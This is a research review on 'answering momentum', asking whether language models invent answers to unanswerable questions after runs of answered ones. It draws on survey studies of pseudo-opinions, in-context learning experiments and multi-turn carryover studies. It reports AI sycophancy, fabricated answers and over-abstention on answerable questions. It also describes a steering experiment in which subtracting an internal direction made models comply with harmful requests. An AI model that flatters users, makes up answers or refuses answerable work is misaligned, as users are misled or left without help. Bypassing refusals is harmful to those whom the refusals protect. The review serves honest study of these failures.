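A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a model starts a test by treating every share of unanswerable questions from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After k answerable items in a row, the probability that the next item is unanswerable is 1/(k + 2), which is 50% at the start and about 14% after five items. Suppose the next question names an unfamiliar country, and that such names are 20 times as common in unanswerable questions as in answerable ones. The probability that this question is unanswerable is then 95% in a fresh context, but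 only 77% after five answerable items. If the model declines whenever this probability is at least 80%, it will decline the question in a fresh context and answer it after the run.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to a question about an obscure person's birthday. That question has an answer, and five ordinary questions beforehand are no evidence that the model knows it. If momentum comes from inferences about the questioner, it should appear with invented countries and be weak or absent with real but obscure facts, whereas a general habit of answering should affect both. EHQ-3000 contains both kinds of question, so a tester could use it to compare them.

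## Is a habit of saying yes the same as a habit of answering?

A habit of answering is easy to mistake for a habit of agreeing, because both can lead to the same reply. Someone asked whether the government should repeal a law that doesn't exist may say yes because they agree with whatever they hear, or because they would rather give some answer than admit they have never heard of the law. Also asking whether the government should keep the law helps separate the two habits. A person who simply agrees will say yes again, while a person who only avoids "I don't know" could say yes or no. Asking what year the law passed separates them more cleanly, since it gives the person nothing to agree with.

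### Acquiescence and reversed questions

In 1999, Krosnick estimated the size of *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with any question, at around 10%. Some psychologists attribute it to politeness, while some sociologists attribute it to deference to an interviewer who seems to have authority.

Krosnick's own explanation is satisficing, which has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, people go through all four steps of answering but do so carelessly, for example by looking only for reasons to agree. In the strong form, they skip retrieval and judgment and pick whatever seems acceptable. That could be agreeing or saying "don't know", so satisficing could make people answer more unanswerable questions or fewer.

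Survey researchers detect acquiescence with balanced scales, in which half of the statements point one way and half the other. The psychologist Douglas Jackson wrote a second version of a well-known scale of authoritarian attitudes, reversing the meaning of every statement. People who agreed with the first version should have disagreed with the second, which would give a negative correlation. Jackson found a high positive correlation, so many people had apparently agreed with both.

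Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, apply the same idea to language models. Let q₁ be the share of replies that call an act wrong when the question is "Was it wrong?", and q₂ the share that call it wrong when the question is "Was it right?" Then

judgment = (q₁ + q₂)/2

lean = (q₁ − q₂)/2

Suppose a model says yes to the first question 70% of the time and to the second 50% of the time. Then q₁ is 0.70 and q₂, the share of noes to the second question, is 0.50. The judgment is 0.60 and the lean is 0.10 towards yes. Overall, the model says yes 60% of the time, which is 50% plus the lean. Without a lean, it would say yes exactly half the time, whatever its judgment of the act.

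Balancing the wording solves only part of the problem, because someone who agrees with every statement scores in the middle of the scale and looks like a moderate even if they have no opinion.

### Opinions about laws that don't exist

In a study published in 1980, Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a fictitious law, the Public Affairs Act. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981) reports that 33% took a side. Bishop called such replies "pseudo-opinions", according to the University of Cincinnati's *Vanity Fair* (2019).

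Schuman and Presser asked a national sample about two real pieces of legislation, on monetary control and agricultural trade, that almost nobody would have heard of. Between 26% and 31% gave an opinion. An invented law is a better test because no respondent could really know about it.

These people weren't answering at random. Smith describes three ways people come to give an opinion on a law that doesn't exist. They may confuse it with a real one, although this seems to be rare. They may guess from its name what it does, or they may have no idea and pick an answer to hide that. Many of Schuman and Presser's respondents seem to have guessed that the Monetary Control Act was an anti-inflation measure, and supported it because they favoured fighting inflation. The act was actually about bank regulation.

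A language model could make the same kind of guess. A question about an invented treaty may contain enough clues for the model to write a plausible summary without misremembering anything.

A British poll shows that people can have a habit of answering without an obvious habit of agreeing. In *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, Jones reports that 18% of people polled by YouGov gave an opinion on the act, with 9% for repeal and 9% against.

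Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found a similar lack of consistent agreement. In 2006 they asked a British sample about either a fictitious Monetary Control Bill, on which 15% took a side, or a fictitious Agricultural Trade Bill, on which 11% did. Supporters of the monetary bill outnumbered opponents two to one, while opinion on the trade bill was evenly split. The pattern was reversed in Schuman and Presser's American sample, where a majority supported the trade legislation and opinion on monetary control was evenly split. A strong, constant lean towards agreement should have produced majorities for both in both countries. However, no one in these comparisons was asked a reversed question, so people's guesses about the bills' content could have hidden a small lean.

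The British rates were lower than the American ones, probably because respondents could choose "neither support nor oppose". Between a fifth and a quarter did, and Sturgis and Smith suspect that many of them were expressing uncertainty without admitting ignorance.

### Who gives an answer

People who knew more about politics were less likely to have an opinion on the Agricultural Trade Bill, but people who said they were more interested in politics were more likely to have one. The odds of having an opinion rose by around 150% with each step up the interest scale. Knowledge and the wish to seem knowledgeable therefore had opposite effects.

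Half of the sample described their interest before hearing about the bill and half afterwards. The link between interest and taking a side was stronger when the interest question came first, though the difference was significant only for the trade bill. This is fairly close to answering momentum, because an earlier response seems to have affected whether people answered an unanswerable question. But the earlier question was about the people themselves, and those who had just called themselves very interested may have wanted to live up to that description. Also, nobody had answered a run of easy questions first.

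In a 1986 follow-up, Bishop and colleagues found that people who gave pseudo-opinions also tended to give substantive answers to other questions in the survey. Having answered before therefore predicts answering again, but this could be because some people answer nearly everything, rather than because of momentum.

The same thing would happen in a study that pooled results from several language models. The models that answer most readily would produce the longest runs of answers and the highest false-answer rates, even if no answer affected the next. M avoids this by comparing each model with itself on the same item.

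### How much permission to say "don't know" helps

A *"don't know" filter* explicitly offers people the option of giving no opinion, either before the question or among the replies. Bishop's team and Schuman and Presser's team each found that a filter cut the share of people giving an opinion on the obscure laws they were asked about from around a third to around a tenth. In another of Bishop's experiments, reported by HuffPost, adding the reply "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share giving an opinion from 24% to 4%.

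These are large reductions from adding one option. Most people who gave a pseudo-opinion evidently did so because the question seemed to require a view. Still, some people answered even when explicitly invited not to.

Filters also have a big effect on ordinary questions. Schuman and Presser found that offering an explicit "don't know" option typically raised the share of people choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. In the 1978 General Social Survey, 4.7% of people said they didn't know where they stood between liberal and conservative when the interviewer didn't mention that reply, and 22.4% said so when the interviewer did.

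It's harder to say whether that second increase is an improvement. Every opinion on an invented law is a false answer, so the filter can only help there. On a real issue, some people who opt out do have something to say. Smith cites the 1956 American election survey, in which about 60% of those who didn't take a side said they had no opinion, while 34% were unsure or thought it depended. A filter could therefore raise the over-abstention rate while it lowers the false-answer rate, as the strict instruction did for Claude Opus 4.7 in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. A survey with only fictitious questions can't measure over-abstention.

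The survey percentages also come from questions about opinions, while honesty tests mostly ask about facts. People admit ignorance of facts much more readily. In one Gallup survey that Smith describes, 96% of Americans had an opinion on the importance of a balanced budget, but 25% said they didn't know whether the budget was currently balanced. So even if a third of people invent an opinion about a law, it doesn't follow that a third would invent the year it passed.

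### Do language models lean towards yes?

In a study published in 2024, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine language models for five survey biases. The study included the first direct test of acquiescence in language models. The models often reacted differently from people. Some wording changes moved their answers in the opposite direction from the human bias. Typing errors, which people mostly ignore, also changed the models' answers.

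Part of that result may come from how the researchers changed the questions. To invite agreement, they added negative phrases such as "wouldn't you say", and a yes or no to a negative question can be ambiguous. Huang and colleagues later measured this ambiguity by having the model start with yes or no and continue with a full sentence. The first word conflicted with the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?"

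In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) avoided the problem by including neutrally worded questions. Five models classified legal texts in English, German and Polish, and each request was independent of the others. In the neutral version, the models chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether the first label was right, whether the model agreed that it was, or whether the model disagreed.

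In English, all five models chose the first label less often when the choice was rephrased as a yes-or-no question. GPT-4o chose it for 63% of the texts in the neutral version but answered yes for only 37% in the yes-or-no version. Braun concludes that models tend to answer "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement.

The counts for the two opposite questions don't support this conclusion, though. A model with no lean toward yes or no should say yes to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" about the same label, or half the time across the pair. The table gives the English results.

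| Model | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this measure, four of the models lean towards yes and GPT-4o hardly leans either way. In Polish all five lean towards yes, with averages from 53% to 81%, while the German results are mixed. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing noes to the "disagree" question with choices of the second label in the neutral version, although a no to that question stands for the first label. The neutral version also listed the labels in the same order every time, so a preference for the first option could explain part of the drop. The table isn't conclusive either, because a model that misreads "disagree" would also say yes too often.

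More recent models lean towards no, at least on moral questions. Huang and colleagues gave eight models up to 105 short stories in six languages and asked about each act in both wordings. For plain questions, the models leaned towards no in all 48 combinations of model and language. The lean averaged −0.11, meaning the models said yes about 39% of the time. The eight models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, so the lean isn't limited to old or small systems.

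A model that favours the word "no" doesn't necessarily favour disagreeing. Huang (2026) separated the two tendencies in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 1.35 million trials with ten models and 20 moral dilemmas. One set of questions varied which answer "yes" stood for and whether "yes" or "no" came first. Another replaced the words with neutral letters, so any remaining preference for the affirmative verdict couldn't come from the word "yes".

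On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91 on the ordinary comparison of opposite questions, because it said "no" almost regardless of what "no" meant. The word itself accounted for −0.70 of this score and its position for the rest. When neutral letters replaced "yes" and "no", the model had no clear preference for either verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning scored only −0.08 on the ordinary comparison, but with letters it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. This is closer to acquiescence in people, and a test that only reversed its yes-or-no questions would have missed it.

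### Do models use a "don't know" option?

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested what happens when this option is removed. They gave nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, in their original form and several altered forms, and ran each form 25 times, for 167,400 simulated interviews in total. The prompt told the model to pick one of the listed options.

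Without a "don't know" option, most of the larger models answered much as before. Some smaller ones, particularly Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, shifted slightly towards the middle of the scale, perhaps because a middle answer was the closest to having no opinion. The British respondents did something similar with the fictitious bills.

Pressure to answer had mixed effects. Rupprecht and colleagues added a sentence saying that the research was important and that the model had better not refuse. Larger models either didn't change or chose "don't know" slightly less often, while Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B declined more often on most topics.

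All nine models also favoured whichever option came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose one answer more than 20 times as often when that answer was listed last as when it was listed first. An honesty test that always lists "I don't know" last could therefore make a model look cautious because of the option's position.

The study doesn't provide a false-answer rate, since questions about values have no correct answers. Its non-response figures combine "don't know" with replies that didn't follow the format, so they reflect refusal and formatting as well as abstention. Qwen2.5-7B gave no usable answer to 91.3% of the questions about elections, probably because of restrictions on the topic more than uncertainty.

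### A lean that is there from the first question

Braun and Huang both gave each question a fresh context, so the biases they measured can't have come from earlier items. A model biased towards yes may accept the false assumption in "Did the Public Affairs Act of 1975 create a new agency?" even if that is the only question it gets. This bias, called acquiescence, can therefore raise the false-answer rate without any order effect.

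Suppose two models each get 100 yes-or-no questions about invented laws, half in one wording and half in the reverse. The first answers yes 25 times, no 5 times and "I don't know" 70 times. The second answers yes 15 times, no 15 times and "I don't know" 70 times. Both have a false-answer rate of 30%, but only the first leans towards yes. If each model gives the same answers after a run of answerable questions as in a fresh context, M is zero for both, because the fresh-context rate already includes the lean.

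A tester who leaves out the fresh-context comparison could mistake a lean towards yes for momentum. For example, a test might begin with open questions about real countries and end with yes-or-no questions about invented ones. A model with this lean would give more false answers near the end because of the question format rather than momentum. Using the same formats for real and invented countries removes this problem.

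A tendency to answer "no" causes a different problem. If someone asks whether Parliament has repealed an invented law, "no" is literally true, since there was nothing to repeal, but it also implies that the law existed. A grader who accepts that answer will overestimate the model's honesty, and the newer models' preference for "no" would make this happen often. Open questions such as "What did the law change?" avoid both tendencies, because the model has to invent something to answer them. Yes-or-no questions are still useful for measuring acquiescence if they come in both wordings and the tester reports the share of questions answered separately from the share of yeses.

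## Do solved examples in the prompt change how readily a model answers?

A researcher can partly test momentum by putting answered examples ahead of an unanswerable question and seeing whether the false-answer rate rises. These examples differ from a run of earlier test items mainly because the researcher, rather than the model, wrote the answers.

Examples affect a model without training it, simply by adding to its context. With k examples, each a question x and an answer y, the probability of giving answer y to a new question x is

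P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

instead of P(y | x). Researchers call this *in-context learning*. For example, a few film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" are enough to get a general-purpose model to label the next one.

### What the early studies predict

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) put four labelled film reviews before each test review. Half the test reviews were positive and half negative, but a small version of OpenAI's GPT-3 favoured whichever label was more common among the examples. It also favoured the label of the last example, sometimes enough to outweigh the majority. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative.

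If answering and declining work like two labels, a prompt in which every example has an answer should push a model towards answering, because that is both the most common label and the most recent one. But a label such as "positive" is the same word every time, while quiz answers differ from question to question. To continue a run of answers, the model has to pick up the more abstract pattern that every question gets one. "I don't know" is closer to a label, so a declined example may be easier to imitate than an answered one.

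Models can also copy an example answer when the examples have different answers. In a test of factual recall, GPT-3 repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, although the correct answer was among them in only 24.7% of cases. A false answer after a run of questions could therefore be a repeat of an earlier answer, which a tester can easily check.

GPT-3's bias in classifying the film reviews was mostly a shift in threshold. With one prompt, it gave too many reviews a high probability of being positive, so the usual 50% cut-off produced many errors. A cut-off of 68% would have given 94% accuracy, so the model could still distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. If answered examples affect abstention in the same way, they should lower the criterion c and leave d′ roughly unchanged.

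The order of the examples also affects accuracy. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of the same four reviews. Some gave an accuracy above 85% and others about 50%, which is no better than chance. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next size down. Most of the bad orders made the model choose one label far too often. *Order Matters* (2025) also found it hard to find an order that works well everywhere.

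These results suggest that a study with one set of examples in one order can be misleading, because another order might affect the same model differently. They aren't enough to predict whether answered examples raise or lower the false-answer rate.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples' correct labels with random ones. This lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points in nearly all the models they tested. Using random English words as labels lowered performance by a further 5 to 16 points in models that had to produce the label themselves, because the examples no longer showed which responses were possible. Min and colleagues concluded that examples help mainly by showing the set of allowed responses, the kind of question to expect and the layout.

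On this account, a prompt with only answered examples should reduce abstention because it doesn't show "I don't know" as a response. One declined example would add that response, and further ones should matter much less. If the instructions already offer abstention, answered examples should have little effect, whereas the label-frequency account predicts that they would still push the model towards answering.

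The allowed responses can have a large effect even when the prompt contains no solved examples. In one comparison in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding "Unknown" to the answer options cut Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 76.5% to 54.1%, and the model chose "Unknown" 38.6% of the time. In another comparison, it chose "Unknown" only 0.2% of the time, so the effect depends heavily on the questions.

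### Answered examples before radiology questions

Sinha and McDonald (2026) ran the closest test so far in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*. They gave 13 models 614 questions about 104 reports. Physicians had written the questions from each patient's referral without seeing the report, and 154 of the questions had no answer in the report. A model had to copy the answer from the report or mark the question unanswerable, and the instructions always described both options.

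Each model answered all the questions under four conditions. The first had no examples. The second added an answerable question about a report's findings, the third added an answerable question about a radiologist's overall impression, and the fourth added an unanswerable question. Each example came with a short explanation, and every model got the same examples in the same order.

| Examples before the question | False-answer rate, all 13 models | Over-abstention rate, all 13 models | False-answer rate, Llama 4 Scout | False-answer rate, other 12 models |
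|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 11.7% | 26.0% | 16.8% |
| One answered | 18.3% | 10.8% | 40.3% | 16.4% |
| Two answered | 17.1% | 10.5% | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| Two answered, one declined | 14.3% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |

Two answered examples left the average false-answer rate almost unchanged. With the examples counted as earlier items, M(2) is about −0.004, or 8 fewer false answers out of 2,002. Momentum would have made M(2) positive, so the result counts against a general effect, at least after a short run of answers and when the model is clearly allowed to abstain.

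With two answered examples in the prompt, the models gave 62 new false answers and no longer gave 70 of the false answers they had given without examples. The false-answer rate rose in four models, fell in seven and stayed the same in two.

Llama 4 Scout is the main exception. Without examples, it gave false answers to 40 of the 154 unanswerable questions. After one answered example it gave 62, the highest rate in the study. It also declined fewer answerable questions, 5.4% instead of 10.0%. Its criterion c fell from −0.32 to −0.68, while d′ changed only from 1.93 to 1.85. These changes are consistent with a lower threshold for answering and fit the momentum hypothesis well. However, with a second answered example, false answers fell to 53, so the effect didn't grow with the length of the run.

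Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models in the study, show the same pattern more weakly. After two answered examples, Opus 5 gave 31 false answers, up from 25, and Sonnet 5 gave 29, up from 26. Both also declined fewer answerable questions. We can't conclude much from such small differences, and more of the change could be random because these two models ran at their providers' default temperature, while the other 11 ran at zero.

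By contrast, DeepSeek V3.2's false answers fell from 40 to 27. Its over-abstention rate also fell, from 13.0% to 9.3%, so the examples seem to have helped it tell the two kinds of question apart. This makes the flat average harder to interpret, because answered examples show a model how the task works as well as giving it a run of answers. Better discrimination could hide a lower threshold for answering. Calculated from the average rates, discrimination (d′) rose from 2.13 to 2.20 and the threshold (c) fell from −0.13 to −0.15. Both changes fit this explanation, but they are tiny.

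### What one declined example changed

The unanswerable example had a clearer effect, lowering the average false-answer rate from 17.1% to 14.3% and raising the over-abstention rate from 10.5% to 14.2%. The criterion calculated from these averages rose from −0.15 to 0.00, while d′ fell slightly to 2.14, so the models had mostly become more reluctant to answer any question.

Twelve of the 13 models declined more answerable questions, but only seven gave fewer false answers. The models gave 55 fewer false answers in total, and Llama 4 Scout accounted for 34 of that reduction. They also newly declined answerable questions 272 times. About three-quarters of the answers lost this way had been reasonably good, scoring at least 0.5 out of 1 for word overlap with the reference answer. The quality of the remaining answers hardly changed.

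Sinha and McDonald also tried a method without examples, which kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered the question. This lowered the false-answer rate by about 4 points and raised over-abstention by about 1. That is a much better tradeoff than the declined example, which lowered false answers by 2.8 points and raised over-abstention by 3.7, but it requires running 13 models on every question.

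The allowed-responses account explains only part of these results. The instructions already let the models abstain, so the account correctly predicts that answered examples would have little effect on average, but it doesn't explain why the declined example had more. Recency could explain that, because the declined example came last. Its content may also have mattered. The question was about gallbladder stones, but the patient in the report no longer had a gallbladder and instead had a stone in the bile duct. Seeing the question declined when the report came so close to answering it could have made the models stricter about what counts as an answer.

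The study can't separate these explanations. It used one set of examples, always put the unanswerable one last, and changed the number and type of examples together. Replacing the unanswerable example with a third answered one would have shown how much of the effect came from having three examples. All the reports came from one institution.

Two answers are also a very short run. If momentum takes five or ten answers to build up, this experiment would have missed it. The researchers also wrote the answers themselves, and a model's own earlier answers might affect its later ones differently.

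### Examples without permission to abstain

The effect of answered examples might be larger when nothing in the prompt mentions abstention. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this with three models in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*. The models answered questions about passages from three datasets. In one of these, SQuAD 2.0, half of the questions had no answer in the passage. One prompt only asked for an answer, while another included a hint explaining what to do if the passage didn't contain one.

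The study reports an F1 score for detecting unanswerable questions. The score combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer with the share of its abstentions that were correct, and the maximum is 100. The table gives the results for SQuAD 2.0.

| Model | No examples | Two answered | Hint, no examples | Hint, one answered and one declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xxl | 37.3 | 52.6 | 91.5 | 91.2 |
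| Flan-UL2 | 46.3 | 67.7 | 92.3 | 92.5 |
| OPT-IML | 43.9 | 10.0 | 85.4 | 79.3 |

OPT-IML behaved as the momentum hypothesis predicts. The study doesn't report a false-answer rate, but the F1 scores limit what it could have been. If at least half of the model's abstentions were correct, its false-answer rate rose from between 61% and 72% without examples to about 95% after two answered examples. Its F1 score also fell on the other two datasets.

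The two Flan models got better at detecting unanswerable questions when given the same kind of examples, which neither the label-frequency account nor the allowed-responses account predicts. As with the radiology questions, they may have learned something about the task that outweighed any added tendency to answer. The choice of examples also mattered, since Flan-T5-xxl's score on SQuAD 2.0 had a standard deviation of 11.7 points across the three sets Slobodkin and colleagues used.

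The hint had a much larger effect than the examples in every model. With the hint in the prompt, adding one answered and one declined example hardly changed the Flan models' scores on SQuAD 2.0. On MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require several facts, the same addition cut OPT-IML's score from 54.1 to 27.5. OPT-IML most likely answered more of the unanswerable questions, so including a declined example doesn't guarantee more abstention.

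### Changing the share of declined examples

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, compared a prompt containing six answered examples with one containing three answered examples and three that ended in "I don't know". With the second prompt, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 55.3% on trivia questions and from 37.1% to 18.1% on questions from Google searches. Accuracy fell on all four datasets for both models in the study.

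In one case, An and Xu sampled ten responses to a question about Coca-Cola's juice brand with each set of examples. With six answered examples, Llama 3 8B was right seven times. With the mixed examples, it was right twice, wrong once and abstained seven times, although it evidently knew the answer.

The declined examples may have made the model too cautious, but the second prompt also included an instruction to say "I don't know" when the model didn't know the answer, which could have caused some or all of the change. A third prompt with the same instruction and six answered examples would have isolated the effect of the examples.

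In *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2024) used four answerable and four unanswerable examples. Half of their 5,200 test problems were also unanswerable. One of the examples asks how many toys a boy has after his parents each give him "several". Adding the examples to the question made models much better at recognising unanswerable problems, and so did adding a written instruction without examples. The difference between these two methods shrank as models got larger.

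The prompt in that study ended with an answered example, so a preference for the most recent type of response can't explain the improvement. The study therefore complements the radiology experiment, where the declined example always came last. But Sun and colleagues didn't try eight answered examples, so their results don't show what a run of answers would do.

Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, come closer to testing a run of answers in which abstention was clearly possible. They gave models multiple-choice medical questions and added "Abstain" as an option. Before each ordinary question, they placed four similar solved examples that included this option but never had it as the answer. If models simply favour the most common type of response, these examples should have made them abstain less, but the abstention rate changed very little.

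The researchers also removed an important detail from each question and used a different pool of examples. Abstaining was the right answer for about a quarter of them, so the average prompt included about one example of abstaining. The examples again made little difference.

Neither result is strong evidence against momentum. The examples that never used "Abstain" came only before questions with their details intact, so they could affect over-abstention but not the false-answer rate. The models also rarely abstained to begin with. In a small sample of the altered questions, annotators judged abstaining appropriate for 38, and the models abstained on only five of those. The prompt probably contributed, because it said that exactly one option was correct and asked for the model's best effort.

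None of these studies keeps the instructions and the number of examples the same while changing only how many examples end in "I don't know". A researcher could use six examples and vary that number from zero to six. If the effect depends on which responses the examples show are allowed, most of the increase in abstention should come with the first "I don't know". If it depends on how often each response appears, abstention should keep rising as more of the six examples end that way.

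## Does a model's earlier behaviour in a conversation carry over to the next question?

The model itself usually wrote the earlier answers in a conversation, unlike the solved examples in a prompt. Its correct answers, mistakes and refusals could all carry over to the next question.

*Old Habits Die Hard* (Simhi, Barez and colleagues, 2026) looked for carryover in simulated conversations. The researchers studied wrong answers to trivia questions, refusals of requests a model might judge harmful, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they seem to want to hear. They used two datasets for each behaviour. In one sycophancy set, the user suggests a correct answer but doubts it, and a sycophantic model doubts it too. In the other, the user claims expertise and gives a wrong answer, and a sycophantic model agrees.

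Three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B) each had 100 conversations of 20 turns per dataset. The researchers ordered the questions so that each one followed the most similar question available. Every conversation opened with a solved example, which in the refusal datasets was a refusal.

### The transition matrix and its trace

Simhi and colleagues gave each turn one of two labels, depending on whether the behaviour occurred. They then counted how often each label followed each other label. For wrong answers on TriviaQA, one of the trivia datasets, the averages across the three models were:

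| Previous answer | Next answer wrong | Next answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Right | 0.32 | 0.68 |

This is a transition matrix. Its *trace* is the sum of the two entries for staying in the same state, here 0.44 + 0.68 = 1.12. If the previous answer made no difference, the two rows would be identical and the trace would be exactly 1. The amount above 1 is the gap between the rows, so wrong answers were 12 percentage points more common after a wrong answer than after a right one.

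The next table gives the results for all six datasets. The last two columns come from checks described below. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Dataset | Rate after the same behaviour | Rate after its absence | Trace | Trace, shuffled questions | Trace, same question (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
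| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a right answer | 55% | 23% | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 25% | 11% | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

Two closed models gave similar figures. The traces for wrong answers were 1.14 and 1.02 for GPT-5, and 1.10 and 1.04 for Claude Opus 4.5. The traces for sycophancy ranged from 0.99 to 1.40. The researchers left out refusal because the providers' filters would have interfered.

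The wrong-answer results are limited as evidence about honesty because a program labelled any reply that didn't match the reference answer as wrong, which would include "I don't know". A model that abstained twice in a row would therefore look the same as one that made two mistakes in a row.

### Similar questions are often similarly hard

The researchers put similar questions next to each other, so hard questions probably tended to follow hard ones. This could produce a trace above 1 even if no answer influenced the next.

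Suppose a model answers 1,000 easy questions in a row and then 1,000 hard ones. It gets 20% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones wrong, and no answer affects any other. The next answer is also wrong after 40 of the 200 easy mistakes and 360 of the 600 hard ones, which is 50% overall. Similarly, 800 of the 1,200 right answers, or 67%, are followed by another right answer. The trace is about 0.50 + 0.67 = 1.17, higher than either of the wrong-answer results, even though there is no carryover.

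In general, when difficulty comes in long blocks and there is no carryover,

trace = 1 + V / [m(1 − m)]

where m is the average error rate and V is the variance of the error rate across blocks. In the example this is 1 + 0.04/0.24. The TriviaQA result would need a smaller spread, such as half the questions in blocks with an error rate of 20% and half in blocks with 53%.

The problem could be worse for refusal, because models refuse some topics almost every time and others almost never. If a model always refused half of the topics and never refused the other half, long blocks of questions from each half would give a trace close to 2 without any carryover.

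Shuffling the questions removes this clustering. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled them, the average trace across the six datasets fell from 1.31 to 1.06, and for wrong answers it fell to 1.00 and 1.01. The drop could mean that carryover depends on a coherent topic, as they conclude, but we would also expect it if most of the original effect came from clustered difficulty.

They also found that the immediately preceding turn has the strongest link to the next one, while turns two and three steps back have a smaller but still positive link. This pattern is not proof of carryover either, because the link also fades with distance in the example above. There, a wrong answer one step back raises the chance of another by 17 points. When the previous answer was wrong, a wrong answer two steps back raises that chance by another 12 points.

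The best check in the study holds the question fixed. Simhi and colleagues cut the pool to 200 questions, so that the same question came up in several conversations, and compared Llama's responses to it after different earlier behaviour. The trace was about 1.03 for both wrong-answer datasets, so a previous mistake made little difference. It stayed well above 1 for sycophancy and for SORRY-Bench, which is better evidence of real carryover. The two probabilities that add up to the trace appear to be switched in the published table, but this doesn't affect their sum. The model still produced the previous response itself, so that response wasn't randomly assigned.

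Even a large trace wouldn't establish answering momentum. The trace compares responses after a behaviour with responses after its absence, while M compares responses after a run of answers with responses in a fresh context. Suppose a model answers a borderline request 70% of the time in a fresh context, 70% of the time after answering another request, and 20% of the time after refusing one. The trace is 1.5, but M is zero because only the refusal had an effect. The refusal conversations in this study can't provide a fresh-context baseline, since each began with an example of a refusal.

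### Does refusal carryover apply to abstention?

Refusal had the highest traces in the sorted conversations. Like abstention, it leaves the user without an answer. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* tested how similar the two are inside a model.

The researchers recorded the numbers a model computes internally when it reads a prompt. They averaged these over unanswerable questions, subtracted the average for answerable ones, and combined the differences from three datasets into a single "abstention direction". They built a "refusal direction" in much the same way from harmful and harmless prompts. Adding a direction to the model's internal numbers while it writes shows which behaviour that direction affects.

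Adding the abstention direction made three models abstain on 78% to 100% of answerable questions they had previously answered. A random direction of the same size had this effect on at most 13%. The abstention direction also produced different wording from the refusal direction. When Llama 3.1 was asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, it replied with the abstention direction that there was no record of such a person, and with the refusal direction that it couldn't provide information on that.

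The abstention and refusal directions are distinct but overlap. Their similarity ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 across the three models, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Subtracting the abstention direction also made the models comply with 72% to 100% of harmful requests, almost all of which they normally refuse. Removing the part shared with the refusal direction reduced this effect in two of the three models but didn't eliminate it.

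A history that makes a model refuse more could therefore also make it abstain more. However, the researchers changed the model's internal numbers directly and didn't vary the conversation. Their results make such a link plausible but give no reason to expect a trace near 1.6 for abstention.

### What happens when earlier replies disappear

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether a model's replies matter. Five models worked on tasks such as coding, mathematics and database queries, and the user revealed each task's requirements over several turns. After a conversation ended, the researchers replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again.

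On the tasks graded as right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures became successes, and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Across all tasks, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the change varied widely by type of task. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling functions but fell by 0.133 on coding, perhaps because the later code built on earlier code that was no longer there.

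Two controls make the result more convincing. Replacing the replies with filler of about the same length had nearly the same effect, so a shorter context wasn't the main cause. The researchers also had one model rewrite its answers in 40 conversations without changing the history. Scores were better with the edited histories, so ordinary variation between attempts can't account for the whole improvement.

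Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly. On average, this improved the final score at 32% of positions, lowered it at 11% and made no difference at the rest. A reply's effect was almost unrelated to its distance from the final request, whereas the trivia and refusal conversations showed a stronger link to the previous turn. Every reply in Li and colleagues' conversations was about the same task, so an early misunderstanding could still matter at the end.

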